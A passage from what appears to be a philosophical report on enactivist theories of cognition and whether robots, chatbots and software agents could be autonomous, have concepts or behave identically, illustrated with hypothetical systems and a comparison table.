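A robot has a physical body, but that may not be enough either. A robot that returns to its charger whenever its battery falls to 10% regulates its behaviour in relation to a limit, as adaptivity requires. But if it fails to recharge, it just stops, and anyone can plug it in again. A robot that wore out, and had to find and fit its own spare parts, would come closer to autonomy. Froese and Ziemke think building a robot with a full metabolism is impractical, and perhaps impossible, but they leave open whether a robot could meet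 their requirements without one.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss an alternative, sensorimotor autonomy, in which a pattern of interaction sustains itself. Habits are the usual example. Cycling every day maintains the strength and balance that make cycling easy, and a cyclist who stops gradually loses them. The habit is precarious even though the cyclist's life isn't in danger, and it can make some things matter, such as a blocked cycle path.

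This version could apply to machines. A chatbot with fixed weights doesn't qualify, because its tendency to end replies with a question doesn't grow with use or fade with disuse. A chatbot that kept learning from its own conversations might qualify, because each question it asked would become part of what it learned from, and the habit would help to maintain itself.

Software agents can have something like a livelihood. Suppose an agent rents its own server and pays the bill by translating documents, taking more work when money is short. If its balance reaches zero, the provider deletes it, so its continued existence depends on what it does. It relies on others to repair the server and generate the electricity, much as people rely on others to grow some of their food. An enactivist could object that a programmer told the agent to watch its balance, just as a programmer gave Parisi's robot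 its thirst. But the robot came to no harm if it ignored its thirst, whereas this agent would cease to exist if it ignored its balance.

### Do these conditions describe life or thought?

Functionalists can accept nearly everything enactivists say about bacteria but deny that it bears on cognition. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate the functionalist view with an example. You take an umbrella because you have read that it will rain and you know that umbrellas keep people dry. On this view, the inference is what matters. You didn't see any rain, so a model that has only read the forecast is in the same position. It can't pick up an umbrella, but it could tell you to take yours or send a signal to close the car windows.

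They answer that this counts too many systems as agents, because not every output is an action. They may be right about agency, but having a concept doesn't obviously require acting on one's own behalf. It requires a reusable representation, and a functionalist can ask why only a system that must act to keep itself from falling apart could have a representation of lemons.

Human cases raise problems for both sides. A patient whose heart and lungs have failed may depend entirely on machines and still think about lemons, so a thinker doesn't have to keep their own body going. A hunger striker acts against their survival for the sake of a cause, so some things matter to people for reasons other than staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain both cases, because they allow that a network of habits and commitments can sustain itself as a cell does. For example, a philosopher who struggles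 to write a good paper is maintaining their identity as a philosopher rather than their metabolism.

But the more enactivists rely on habits and identities, the less they can argue from the fact that chatbots aren't alive. They then have to show that no artificial system could have a self-sustaining network of habits, and the chatbot that learns from its own conversations suggests that this would be hard. The enactive conditions seem more convincing as an account of what it is for something to matter to a system than as a test of whether the system has the concept of a lemon.

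The three theories also give different verdicts on the same systems, so there is no single enactive answer about machines.

| System | Skill at exploring things | Keeps itself going | Takes part in linguistic practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Simple | Yes | No |
| Chatbot | Only through its users | No | Disputed |
| Coding agent | With files and programs | No | Disputed |
| Robot that recharges itself | With physical objects | Only in a weak sense | Only if it uses language, and then disputed |
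| Human adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Same transcript, different behaviour

Enactive theories also change what it means for two systems to behave identically, because they treat behaviour as interaction with an environment. So far, this report has used the word to mean the outputs a system gives to its inputs. Suppose two software agents each send the command "delete record 7" and receive the reply "done", but one is connected to a clinic's real records and the other to a practice copy. Their transcripts are the same, but only the first agent has deleted a patient's record, so on the enactive view they haven't behaved identically.

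The difference can also lie in the system itself. Barandiaran and Almendros contrast a person who reaches for a bicycle with one whom the wind blows towards it. A camera might record the same movement, but only the first person has acted. An enactivist would draw a similar distinction if an agent that pays for its own server and an ordinary chatbot both typed "I need to finish this job", because the job helps to keep the agent in existence, while the chatbot has nothing at stake in it.

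A more modest point is that one transcript records only one of the courses an interaction could have taken. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that the behaviour of AI systems depends on the path an exchange has followed, including the prompts, tools and system memory. She therefore recommends studying how a system's behaviour unfolds and responds to disturbances, instead of scoring separate outputs. Two triage systems might produce the same consultation but respond differently if the patient's second message were slightly changed. This is a reason to test whether systems give the same outputs for all possible sequences of inputs, but it doesn't require a new definition of behaviour, and two systems could in principle pass the test.

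The stronger claim is that even two systems that passed might not behave identically, because their outputs could have different effects on the world or on the systems themselves. On the second theory, two systems would behave identically only if they sustained themselves in the same way, through the same interactions with the same things. They would then make sense of their surroundings in the same way, whatever their internal states were like. But this conclusion follows almost by definition, and few pairs of artificial systems would behave identically in this sense.

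Someone who prefers the ordinary definition can still describe these cases. The two agents that sent the delete command produced the same outputs in different surroundings, and the two that typed about finishing the job differ in what happens to them if they fail. Neither difference appears in a transcript, so anyone looking for them has to check where a system's outputs go and what depends on them.
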